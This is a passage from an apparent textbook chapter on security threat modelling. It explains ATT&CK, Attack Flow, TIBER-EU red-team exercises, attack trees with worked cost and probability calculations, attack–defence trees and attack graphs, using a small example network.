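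The Diamond Model leaves out attacks that nobody has tried. If an intruder took the route a-c-d, the activity thread would not include b. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest laying activity threads over an attack graph to show both the possible routes and the ones real attackers prefer.

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK catalogues attacker behaviour observed in many intrusions. MITRE's researchers made the first version in September 2013 for exercises on part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Strom and colleagues recount that the exercises assumed the attacker had already broken in, so the catalogue began with the activity that the kill chain condenses into its last phases. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

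In MITRE ATT&CK, a tactic is a short-term aim, such as lateral movement. A technique is a means of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Separate catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 78 techniques each. Across the three catalogues, MITRE describes 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, including new entries on attacks against US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

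ATT&CK catalogues techniques without imposing an order on them, and an attacker can use the same tactic several times or not at all. This table describes path a-c-d in both vocabularies and adds the supporting actions that the original table of attack steps omitted.

| What the attacker does | Kill-chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds W from the internet | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
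| Prepares the attack on W | Weaponization | Resource Development |
| Takes control of W (step a) | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Keeps access to W | Installation | Persistence |
| Operates W remotely | Command and control | Command and Control |
| Looks for other machines from W | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| Takes control of F (step c) | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
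| Reaches and reads D (step d) | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement, Collection |
| Copies the data out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

ATT&CK distinguishes four aims where the kill chain has one phase. But the right-hand column alone does not show that the attacker needs F before taking step d, or that b offers a shortcut. A technique's entry also does not show whether W can reach F in a particular company. The catalogue records known behaviour, so a new method is absent until somebody has seen and reported it. Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK is not a full list of ways to attack software. They also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones.

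### Attack Flow

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed Attack Flow to show the sequence of techniques in an attack. In *Attack Flow*, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) explain that a list of techniques doesn't show what made the next step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack.

The main unit is an action, which is one use of a technique. In the data model described by MITRE Engenuity, an asset is anything that an action targets, a condition is a possible state or outcome, and an operator joins paths with AND or OR. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also lets users record which assets an action changes or depends on and its possible effects. For the example network, action a would lead to the condition "attacker controls W". One branch would then go through b and another through c and d, and an OR operator would join them before the condition "attacker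 reads D".

The order of a flow comes from the evidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* advises users to begin with reconnaissance, preparation or initial access. If investigators do not know how the attacker got in, the flow should begin with a condition that states this. If they have identified several possible ways in, an OR operator should join them. Attack Flow leaves out most of what a program would need to discover a new path. A flow contains only the branches that somebody has drawn, and the basic elements don't include each action's chance of success or cost.

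Version 4, released on 30 July 2026, uses AI to draft a flow from a report or web page, and machine learning to suggest techniques that often occur alongside those already in the flow. Cunningham and Robbins tell users to check the result against the source material, but they give no figures for how often the drafts or suggestions are right. A technique that often accompanies another may not have occurred in the incident being modelled, so accepting a suggestion without checking it can make a flow look more complete while making it less accurate.

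### Misuse cases and CORAS

Two other kinds of model help people discuss what a system should prevent, often before there is a network to scan. A software designer drawing a misuse-case diagram might put "outsider copies customer records" next to "clerk looks up a customer", then add a safeguard against the copying. The diagram shows unwanted uses of the system, but not the order of an attack, the machines involved or the exploits used.

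CORAS is a risk analysis method in which people draw diagrams together in workshops. A typical diagram runs from a threat, through a vulnerability and a scenario, to an unwanted incident and the asset it would harm. The main units are scenarios and incidents, and arrows show which leads to which. Participants can add estimates of likelihood and consequence. Neither method normally gives a tool enough technical detail to carry out the attack, but analysts can use either to decide which attacks to model more closely.

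### Building a red-team exercise

A red team can combine these models, and the TIBER-EU framework shows how in an official exercise. Suppose the company with W, F and D is a bank that takes such a test.

Analysts first write the threat-intelligence report, and can draw on ATT&CK's entries on known groups. Suppose they find one group that sends false invoices and another that enters through web servers, moves through file servers and steals customer records. The bank wants to test how well D is protected, so it chooses the group that steals records.

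The red team then turns the intelligence into a scenario. The attacker starts on the internet with no password, and the goal is to read a harmless test record (the "flag" in TIBER-EU terms) that the bank has placed in D. The scenario must also stay within the agreed limits of the test.

An emulation plan lists an attacker group's actions in order. For each action, it gives the technique, the group's known procedure, the conditions that must hold before the red team starts, and what to do if the action fails. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends Attack Flow for this purpose because it lets red teams base their tests on realistic sequences. If an action fails, the plan might allow a substitute that the group is not known to use. The team is then no longer reproducing the group's known behaviour and should report this.

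The red team carries out the plan on the bank's live systems and records the time of every action. Software such as MITRE's CALDERA can automate some of these actions. Afterwards the two sides compare records. This invented example shows what they might find.

| Red team's action | Time | Blue team's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes control of W (step a) | 10:05 | Alert at 10:06, closed as a false alarm |
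| Looks for other machines | 10:40 | Entry in the logs, no alert |
| Takes control of F (step c) | 13:15 | Nothing |
| Reads the test record in D (step d) | 15:30 | Entry in the logs as a routine backup |
| Copies the record out | 15:50 | Alert at 15:58, connection blocked at 16:20 |

A score of two alerts for five actions would leave out the useful part, which is why each failure happened. The first was an error of judgement, because the alert worked and somebody dismissed it. Step c left no record, so the bank needs better logging on F. For step d, the data exist, but nobody has written a rule to flag use of the backup account at an unusual hour. The reports that TIBER-EU requires from both teams need this sort of detail.

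The exercise provides little information about b. The group in the scenario did not use the direct route from W to D, so a bank could fix every problem in the table and still leave that route unmonitored. Emulation tests one attacker's habits realistically, but it searches a narrower range of attacks.

### Adding ATT&CK labels to generated paths

Automatic tools can search many routes, but their output may be a chain of machine names and CVE numbers that is hard to connect with any known attacker. In *MITRE-ATT&CK Integration for Behavioural HARM-based Attack Simulation*, presented at the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security (ECCWS), Buhnyuy, Fasunlade and colleagues (2026) tried to make such output easier to interpret.

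They extended HARMer, an automated red-team tool built by Enoch and colleagues. HARMer's model has reachable hosts in one layer and each host's weaknesses in another. Their isolated test network had seven hosts, including the protected target, and a scan found 27 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. For each vulnerability, they read the public descriptions and chose the ATT&CK technique closest to the main result of exploiting it. They left out vulnerabilities when it was unclear how an attacker would use them. HARMer then labelled the steps of the paths it generated with the chosen techniques.

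Buhnyuy and colleagues defined four measures but published no numerical result for any of them.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping Coverage Rate | Share of the CVE vulnerabilities matched to a technique | "A substantial proportion" |
| Behavioural Annotation Rate | Share of path steps with an ATT&CK label | Labels carried through to the paths |
| Technique Coverage | Number of different techniques across the paths | "Multiple" techniques |
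| Attack Path Preservation | How far labelling kept the original paths | Feasibility of the paths unchanged |

A reader cannot tell whether they matched 14 of the 27 vulnerabilities or 26. Each label also depended on their judgement, as they acknowledge, and they do not report whether a second person would have chosen the same techniques.

Even perfect scores would not show that the tool had become better at finding attacks. HARMer still selected paths by reachability, the presence of vulnerabilities and the availability of exploits. If it found a-b and a-c-d in the example network without labels, it would find the same two paths with them, so the number of paths, the share of real routes among them and the chance of carrying one out would not change. Attack Path Preservation gives higher scores when the paths stay the same.

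Buhnyuy and colleagues aimed to improve interpretation and did not measure how well the attacks worked, so this is not a failure by their own standard. But they also left to future studies whether the labelled paths help analysts understand attacks or make better decisions. Their experiment shows that labels can be added. Their conclusion that labels improve interpretation is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence that they help users.

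The method also misses weaknesses that have no CVE record. Step d, for example, depends on D's trust in a backup account, which has no CVE identifier. The study would therefore not have given the step an ATT&CK label, although it is clearly lateral movement.

### Technique coverage as a score

Technique Coverage in this study counts what a simulated attacker does. Defenders often use a similar measure, the share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect. It is easy to calculate and show to a manager. In ATT&CK's design document, Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic.

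One of their examples is a built-in Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers use it to learn about a machine they have entered, so ATT&CK includes it under a technique. Administrators use it too, probably far more often, and an alert each time would give the blue team too many false alarms. Logging the command may be enough, but that doesn't cover the whole technique, because an attacker can get the same information in other ways. A team could therefore overstate its coverage by colouring the technique green on its chart after detecting a single procedure.

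The percentage also gives every technique equal weight. A company that detected 226 of the 227 techniques would score 99.6%, but an attacker might still read D if the undetected technique were the one used in step d. The score can also change while the defences stay the same, because MITRE revises the catalogue. In April 2026, for example, it split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Charts based on different versions of the catalogue may therefore not be comparable.

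Strom and colleagues still recommend ATT&CK for finding gaps in defences and for comparing security products before buying them. To address the misuse of coverage, they say that anyone who reports coverage of a technique should be able to explain which procedures they detect. The bank in the example would therefore list the ways in which the record-stealing group has carried out each of its few techniques, and test those on W, F and D.

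## Attack trees

An attack tree starts from one goal, such as reading database D, and works down to the steps that would achieve it. It uses AND and OR to show how the steps lead to the goal, and people can then calculate with the tree. ATT&CK records that attackers move through file servers, but not whether doing so would get a particular attacker to D.

### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees are based on fault trees from safety engineering, which engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the US Minuteman missile. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top and, below it, the component failures that could cause it. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives the example of a small aircraft that fails if both of its engines fail. Each engine fails if its rotor fails or the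 aircraft's only fuel tank is empty.

Security researchers adapted fault trees by replacing the failures with an attacker's actions. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) traces the first such tree to Weiss, who in 1991 drew the ways of gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Salter and colleagues used the name "attack tree" in 1998, a year before the article that made it popular.

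*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for somebody to install the safe badly. Each of these may break down further. Learning the combination by eavesdropping, for instance, requires both listening to the owner and getting the owner to say it. Schneier then assigned invented costs to the steps. The cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knew the combination. If higher pay for that person raised the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker would switch to threats, which would cost $60,000.

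### What a tree means

The root of an attack tree is the attacker's main goal, and the leaves are steps that are not broken down further. The nodes in between are sub-goals. The attacker achieves an OR node by achieving any one of its children, and an AND node only by achieving all of them. A sequential AND, often written SAND, also requires the attacker to achieve the children in a given order.

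For the example network, with its steps a to d, a tree for reading D could look like this:

- Read D (OR)
  - Go directly from W (AND): a, b
  - Go through F (AND): a, c, d

A shorter way to write it is OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, c, d)).

Schneier did not formally define what such a tree means. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines its meaning as the set of attacks it describes, where each attack is a collection of leaves. The tree above means {{a, b}, {a, c, d}}. This set omits the sub-goals because they reflect how the author organised the tree. Researchers used to criticise attack trees as ambiguous, but Mantel and Probst (2019) consider this criticism unjustified now that several formal definitions exist.

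Two trees are equivalent if they describe the same set of attacks. Another analyst might notice that every attack on D begins with W and write AND(a, OR(b, AND(c, d))). Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for converting one tree into another:

1. If a sub-goal under an AND can be achieved in only one way, replace the sub-goal with its steps. AND(a, AND(c, d)) becomes AND(a, c, d).
2. If it can be achieved in several ways, write out the AND once for each. AND(a, OR(b, X)) becomes OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, X)).

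Applying the second rule and then the first turns the other analyst's tree into the original one. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that these rules, used in either direction, preserve a tree's meaning and can convert any tree into any equivalent one. A program can therefore compare two trees by applying the rules to both until neither changes further.

Whether two attack trees count as equivalent can depend on the question being asked. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker who has to open three doors with the same key. Opening three doors is the same as opening one if the question is whether the attack is possible, but not if the question is how long it takes. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition keeps repeated steps, while the main alternative treats a tree as a logical formula, in which repeating a step makes no difference.

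Neither definition records the order of steps, although b is impossible before a. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, point out that even Schneier's examples assume an order, since an attacker has to get access to a hard drive before reading a file on it. Order matters most when calculating time. The usual rule treats steps under a plain AND as parallel, so the longest step sets the total time, but adds the times of steps under a sequential AND (SAND). Suppose the costs in the example are hours, with 2 for a, 3 for b, and 2 each for c and d. With a plain AND, path a-c-d appears to take 2 hours and a-b appears to take 3. With a SAND, they take 6 and 5 hours, so a-b is faster.

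Wideł and colleagues compare three formal definitions that include SAND and differ in how it relates to AND. In a definition that uses paths through a model of the system, SAND is a more specific kind of AND. In Jhawar and colleagues' definition, which represents each attack as a small graph of ordered and parallel steps, neither is a special case of the other.

### Calculating cost and probability

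Most calculations work from the bottom up. The analyst gives each leaf a value, and a fixed rule for each kind of node combines the values of its children, up to the root.

For cost, an AND node adds its children's costs and an OR node takes the smallest. The two branches of the example cost 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the minimum cost of reading D is 5.

The success probability of an AND node is the product of its children's probabilities. Path a-b succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and path a-c-d with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. An OR node succeeds if at least one of its children does, so if its two children succeed with probabilities p and q, its probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Here that is 1 − 0.82 × 0.76, or about 0.377.

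Both probability rules assume that the children are independent, but these two branches are not, because both contain a. The calculation assumes that an attacker who fails to take over W on the first path has another 0.6 chance on the second. If there is only one attempt at W and it fails, both paths fail. If the attacker already controls W, the chance that b works or that c and d both work is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Multiplying this by the 0.6 chance of taking over W counts a only once and gives 0.348.

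The ordinary bottom-up rules give 0.348 for the other analyst's tree, in which a appears once. Two equivalent trees can therefore have different values at the root, depending on what the analyst calculates.

| Quantity | OR rule | AND rule | Tree with a twice | Tree with a once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum cost | smallest | sum | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of the likeliest single attack | largest | product | 0.24 | 0.24 |
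| Probability that at least one attack works | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | product | 0.377 | 0.348 |

Mauw and Oostdijk showed that equivalent trees have equal values if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. The first two rows meet this condition, but the third doesn't. The rules for cost meet it because adding 2 to the smaller of two numbers gives the same result as adding 2 to both and then taking the smaller. The AND rule doesn't distribute over the formula 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

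*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of probability in the table. An attacker who commits to the best path in advance succeeds with probability 0.24, while one who will try every path succeeds with probability 0.348. The probability for an attacker who might give up after failing at b, for fear of an alert, lies between the two, but an ordinary attack tree cannot represent that choice.

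The difference between 0.377 and 0.348 is small, but the same mistake can cause a much larger error. Suppose ten routes led from W to D and each was certain to work once the attacker controlled W. The true probability of reaching D would be 0.6, but treating the ten copies of step a as independent would give more than 0.999.

Double counting can also make an estimate too low. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's aircraft example, each rotor fails with probability 0.4 and the fuel tank is empty with probability 0.3. Each engine therefore fails with probability 0.58, and multiplying the two engines' probabilities gives 0.336 for both failing. The correct probability is 0.412, because one empty tank stops both engines.

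Safety engineers handle dependence by adding the common cause to the tree as a node that several branches share, and the same approach works for attacks. If b and d both relied on the same stolen password, the author could make obtaining that password a shared step. But the author has to know about the common cause, and the shared step makes the calculation harder.

### Why shared steps are hard

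The example was easy to fix because it has an equivalent tree in which every step appears once. Some attacks have no such tree. If copying a backup needs the approval of any two of three administrators, and the attacker can deceive each of them separately, at least one administrator must appear twice in any tree built from AND and OR nodes. The author can draw the repeated step once and connect it to two parents, but the diagram is then no longer strictly a tree, though most researchers still call it an attack tree.

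Shared steps can also make the bottom-up method overestimate the minimum cost of an attack. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to enter an office. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. The attacker can also get past the turnstile by distracting the guard for $30, and through the door by following an employee for $80. The bottom-up method adds the cheapest option at each barrier and gets $110, although one badge would open both for $100.

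The correct answer depends on whether the attacker can reuse the badge. If the guard keeps it, the attacker needs a second one for the door, and $110 is correct. Several existing mathematical frameworks each assume one interpretation of shared steps. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg object that these frameworks leave out quantities that need a different interpretation. They also object that a more general framework, which covers nearly all of these quantities, requires a value for each of infinitely many trees. In their own framework, the analyst specifies the rule for shared steps separately from the rules for AND and OR. To allow for reusing the badge, the calculation passes four minimum costs up the tree instead of two: $0 to pass neither barrier, $80 for the door alone, $30 for the turnstile alone and $100 for both.

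Keeping track of these combinations can become slow, since each additional shared step may double their number. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They showed that a fast method could also be used to decide quickly whether a logical formula can be true, which is a well-known hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg later proved that calculating the exact probability at the root of a fault tree with shared events is also NP-hard.

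| | No shared steps | Shared steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND and OR only | Bottom-up, in time proportional to the size of the tree | NP-hard in general; known exact methods can take exponential time |
| With sequential AND | Bottom-up, with a third rule for SAND | Efficient general method still an open problem in 2022 |

The standard exact method for trees with shared steps uses a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the steps. For the example, it would run as follows:

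1. Does a work? If not, the attack fails.
2. If a works, does b? If so, the attacker reads D.
3. If b fails, does c work? If not, the attack fails.
4. If c works, does d? If so, the attacker reads D. If not, the attack fails.

A program then calculates the chance of success at each question, working from the last question back to the first. It multiplies the chance of each answer by the chance of success after that answer and adds the two results, a rule that *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) gives for fault trees. The chance of success is 0.8 at question 4, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at question 3, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 at question 2, and 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348 at question 1. The flowchart has only one question about step a, so the calculation doesn't count that step twice.

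The calculation is quick once the diagram exists. The diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree, though in practice it is often compact. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard. Programs can also save time by separately analysing any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its root.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method for fault trees keeps the probability of a shared event as a symbol until it can no longer appear twice. In the example, the two paths have probabilities 0.3L and 0.4L, where L is the probability of a. The OR rule gives 0.7L − 0.12L². Both factors in L² refer to the same event, so the method replaces L² with L. This gives 0.58L, which is 0.348 when L is 0.6. The running time is proportional to the size of the tree as long as the number of shared nodes stays below a fixed limit. On fault trees with few shared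 nodes, the method was considerably faster in his experiments than Storm-dft, a leading program that uses decision diagrams.

Counting a shared step twice doesn't affect some quantities. One is the minimum skill an attacker needs, which is the skill required for the hardest step of the easiest attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga proved that the bottom-up method remains correct for such quantities even when branches share steps. An analyst who only needs to know whether a novice could reach D can therefore use this fast method on any tree without SAND nodes.

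### Attack–defence trees

An ordinary attack tree represents a defence only as a change to a number, as when higher pay made Schneier's bribe more expensive. An attack–defence tree gives the defence its own node, attached to the attack it counters. The attack node succeeds only if the attacker completes its steps and the defence is not working. The defence can have its own sub-goals, and the attacker can counter it.

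Kordy, Mauw and colleagues use a data centre to show how a defence can create new attacks. Locks protect the doors, but an intruder could force a lock or get a key, so the company hires a security guard. The guard carries keys to every room, so an intruder could bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard with greater numbers and weapons. Remote video cameras counter all three attacks. An attack tree without defence nodes would not show that some of these attacks exist only because of an earlier defence.

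An attack may help the attacker only by disabling a defence. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) includes an attacker who interferes with the internet's address system to stop a company's software updates. This makes two attacks possible again that the updates had blocked, but does not itself bring the attacker closer to the company's data.

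The bottom-up method can also miscalculate the cost of defence. Suppose that in the example network it costs 4 to repair W, the weakness behind a, and 3, 3 and 5 to repair those behind b, c and d. The company can block an AND by blocking its cheapest child, but to block an OR it must block every child, so the costs are added. On the tree where a appears once, this gives 4, the cost of repairing W. On the equivalent tree where a appears twice, it gives 3 + 3 = 6, because the method adds the cheapest repair for each path, even though repairing W would block both. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defending against all attacks as their example of a quantity that fails the distribution condition.

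Copae and colleagues instead calculate the trade-off between the defender's spending and the attacker's. They assume that the defender acts first and that the attacker sees the defences and chooses the cheapest attack left. With the costs above, single repairs would have these effects:

| Repair | Defender's cost | Attacker's minimum cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 5 |
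| a | 4 | no attack left |
| d | 5 | 5 |

Repairing only c or only d wastes money, because the attacker can still take a-b. Repairing both b and c would block every path but would cost 6, more than repairing a. The sensible choices are to do nothing, repair b or repair a. These form a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both measures. A company with a budget of 3 would choose b, but with one more unit it could repair a and close every path.

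With n possible defences there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Copae and colleagues show that in the worst case all of them belong to the front. Their algorithms discard poor combinations as early as possible and handled random trees of up to 325 nodes. A real company's trees may have more or fewer shared steps than random ones, so the running times are only a rough guide.

### Attacks the author did not think of

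All of these methods analyse only the attacks already in the tree, so a better algorithm does not correct for a missing one. Suppose the analyst who drew the example tree did not know that D trusts a backup account on F, and so left out the path through F. The tree would be AND(a, b), with a success probability of 0.18. If the company then repaired b, the tree would show no remaining attack, although a-c-d would still work.

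Schneier acknowledged that an author may forget an attack. He advised giving the tree to somebody else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. An author can still learn from a hand-written tree that an unlikely-looking attack is the cheapest, but the tree cannot combine steps that nobody wrote down. Wideł and colleagues also call writing large trees by hand "a tedious and error-prone process".

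One response is to generate the tree from system data, using the methods described earlier. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) uses an algorithm that lists every feasible path from the attacker's starting point to the target and merges paths that begin with the same steps. In the example network, it would find the path through F if the data included the backup account. But the number of paths can grow exponentially, and a tree with thousands of branches loses the clarity that made attack trees popular. Language models can also draft trees. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a set of language-model agents for this, but its developers were still collecting experts' assessments when they published it.

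Attack trees generated from network scans also have omissions, since a scan won't reveal an administrator who would take a bribe. People can add such attacks from experience, and a tree can hold them alongside technical ones. Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, includes hidden cameras and programs that record keystrokes. Judging by the tree, an attacker had much easier ways to read the messages than breaking the encryption, so the choice between 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys, which users argued over at the time, hardly mattered.

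The two sources can contribute to one tree. For the example company, a person could write the top level, with branches for bribing an administrator, stealing a backup disk and attacking over the network. A program could then fill in the network branch. Schneier noted that people can reuse trees this way without being experts in every part, because someone who attaches another person's tree needs only the values at its root.

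That shortcut works only if the branches don't share steps. A bribed administrator might also hand over the password for the backup account, which would make d almost certain to succeed. The root value of the network branch would then be wrong. The analyst would have to open the branch and recalculate it with the bribe as a shared step, still guessing the chance that an administrator would accept a bribe.

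## Attack graphs and the probabilities attached to them

In an attack graph, any number of attacks can pass through the same step, so one graph can cover a whole network without repeating the takeover of W on every path. It can have several goals and, unlike a tree, can contain loops. But researchers use the name for different kinds of diagram. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) sorts 70 named varieties by what their points and arrows mean. Depending on the variety, a point can stand for a machine, a weakness, a single condition or the state of an entire network, so a count of points or paths means little unless the reader knows what each point stands for.

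### Graphs of system states

A 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, defines an attack graph as G = (S, →, S₀, Sₛ). S is a set of states, → represents the attacker's possible moves between them, S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the attacker has succeeded. Each state describes everything relevant about the network and the attacker at one moment. For the example network, a state only needs to record what the attacker holds.

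| Attacker holds | Possible next steps |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | a |
| W | b or c |
| W and F | b or d |
| W and D | none needed, goal reached |
| W, F and D | none needed, goal reached |

Only five of the eight combinations of W, F and D appear, because the attacker cannot get F or D without W. Reading down from the start gives the paths a-b, a-c-d and a-c-b. In a-c-b, the attacker takes over F but does not use it.

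To generate such a graph, the user describes the network, the attacker's possible steps and a security requirement, such as "the attacker never reads D". A model checker normally returns only one way to break the requirement. Sheyner and colleagues modified the model checker NuSMV to find all the states from which the attacker can break it and discard the rest. They proved that the graph contains every attack possible in the model and no state that isn't part of an attack.

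A state can also record whether an alarm has sounded. Their test network had an intrusion detection system, software that watches traffic for signs of attack, and they could ask for only the attacks it would miss.

This detail makes the graphs large. The test network, with two target hosts, had 101 reachable states, and its graph took about 5 seconds to build. Sheyner and colleagues then added two hosts, four kinds of attack, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. The new graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows, and took two hours. Model checking took only five minutes of that, so better graph-building code would have helped. But *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that the tool produced a graph with 10 million arrows for ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each.

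Much of a state graph's size comes from repetition. If an attacker can carry out ten steps in any order, the graph contains a separate path for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

Petri nets, an older notation from computer science, describe states and transitions more compactly. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that take tokens from some places and put them in others. A token in a place called "attacker controls W" would allow step b or c. The arrangement of tokens is the current state, so there is no need to draw every state separately. A transition normally uses up the tokens it takes, which suits credentials such as a one-time password. For lasting access, the transition has to put the token back. Lallie and colleagues point out that Petri nets, unlike attack graphs, have a standard visual notation. The number of possible token arrangements can still be enormous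 for a program that explores them all.

### Graphs of conditions

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, also published in 2002, argued that state graphs contain more than an analyst needs. Their dependency graph has one point for each condition, such as "attacker controls W", and labels it with the exploits that can bring it about. On the example network, their method would run as follows:

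1. Mark the conditions that hold at the start, such as the internet's connection to W and the weakness in W.
2. In round 1, apply every step whose preconditions hold. Only a qualifies, so mark "attacker controls W" with a.
3. In round 2, b and c have become possible. Mark "attacker reads D" with b, and "attacker controls F" with c.
4. In round 3, d has become possible. "Attacker reads D" already holds, so just add the label d.
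5. Stop, because nothing new is possible.

The program then works backwards from the goal. The labels on "attacker reads D" lead to b and d, and their preconditions lead to a and c. This finds every step that can contribute to an attack, without listing the attacks. To find a quick attack, the program follows the labels with the lowest round numbers, which gives a-b. The wasteful path a-c-b no longer appears as a separate attack, because b does not depend on c.

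MulVAL stores similar information as logical facts and rules. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a host if a program on the host accepts network connections, the program has a flaw that gives a remote attacker more privileges, and the attacker can reach the program. MulVAL applies such rules repeatedly, and each new fact may allow another rule to apply. Ou, Boyer and McQueen changed MulVAL to record every use of a rule, and their program turns this record into a graph.

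A reader starts at the goal, "attacker reads D". Below it are two boxes, each for the use of a rule, one corresponding to b and the other to d. Either box is enough, so the boxes under a fact work like OR. Below the box for b are the facts it needs: the attacker controls W, W can reach D, and D has the weakness. All must hold, so the facts under a box work like AND. "Attacker controls W" occurs only once, with arrows connecting it to both b and c. Ou and colleagues say a state graph shows how an attack can happen and theirs shows why.

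| Kind of graph | A point is | An arrow means | Size as the network grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State graph | the whole situation at one moment | the attacker takes a step | can grow exponentially |
| Dependency graph | one condition | an exploit leads from one condition to another | polynomial |
| MulVAL's logical graph | a fact, or one use of a rule | one depends on the other | polynomial |

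"Polynomial" here means that the size is limited by some fixed power of the number of hosts, such as its square.

### What monotonicity saves

Dependency graphs stay small because of monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses access or knowledge once gained. If an attacker might take over any of forty hosts, a state graph may need a point for every possible set of compromised hosts, which is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Under monotonicity, the program needs only one yes-or-no entry for each host, and an entry can change from no to yes but never back. Most exploits run from one host to another, and forty hosts form only 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. The program may have to check each pair for several kinds of exploit, and also check 59,280 ordered triples for exploits that involve a third host, but a computer can still do this quickly.

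Ammann and colleagues proved that their method's running time grows no faster than the number of exploits multiplied by the square of the number of conditions, but they didn't report tests on large networks. Ou and colleagues built graphs for up to 1,000 machines, all connected to one another, on an ordinary computer of the time. The running time grew between the square and the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the network made it four to eight times as long. A year earlier, a review by Lippmann and Ingols had found no system that had analysed more than 20 hosts.

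A small graph can contain a vast number of paths. An earlier version of MulVAL listed paths one by one, and Ou and colleagues found that the number of paths grew exponentially when they ran it on a real network of 20 machines. Any tool that ranks complete paths has to deal with this problem, even if the graph was easy to build.

Some attacks do not fit the monotonicity assumption. Ammann and colleagues discuss an exploit that crashes the service it attacks, one that uses up a free port on an intermediate machine, and one that repairs the flaw it came through to keep other attackers out. They think treating these as monotonic does little harm, because an attacker with full control can usually restart the service, can switch a single port between two uses, and does not need the repaired flaw. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers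 and had found none that fitted the assumption less well, though they acknowledge that this is no guarantee.

Monotonic graphs also leave out attackers who get caught, which is a bigger problem for red-team exercises. Suppose step b sets off an alert and the blue team disconnects W. The attacker can no longer try c, but the graph still shows a-c-d as open. The graph is wrong in the same way when an administrator changes a stolen password or a restart removes the attacker's program from memory.

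These errors mostly overstate what an attacker can do. A monotonic model allows every attack that a more detailed model allows, but it may also combine steps that rule each other out. Monotonic graphs are therefore better suited to finding weaknesses to repair than to predicting what an intruder will achieve. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* is more critical, describing methods based on monotonicity as "unable to represent real-world situations". It proposes a more expressive technique, which it also presents as more scalable than model checking.

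### Choosing which steps to block

A defender often wants the smallest set of steps whose removal would leave no path to the goal. In the example network, that set contains only a. Blocking b and c together also works, and both are needed because unblocking either would reopen a path. Sheyner and colleagues call a set with no unnecessary steps "minimal" and reserve "minimum" for a set of the smallest possible size.

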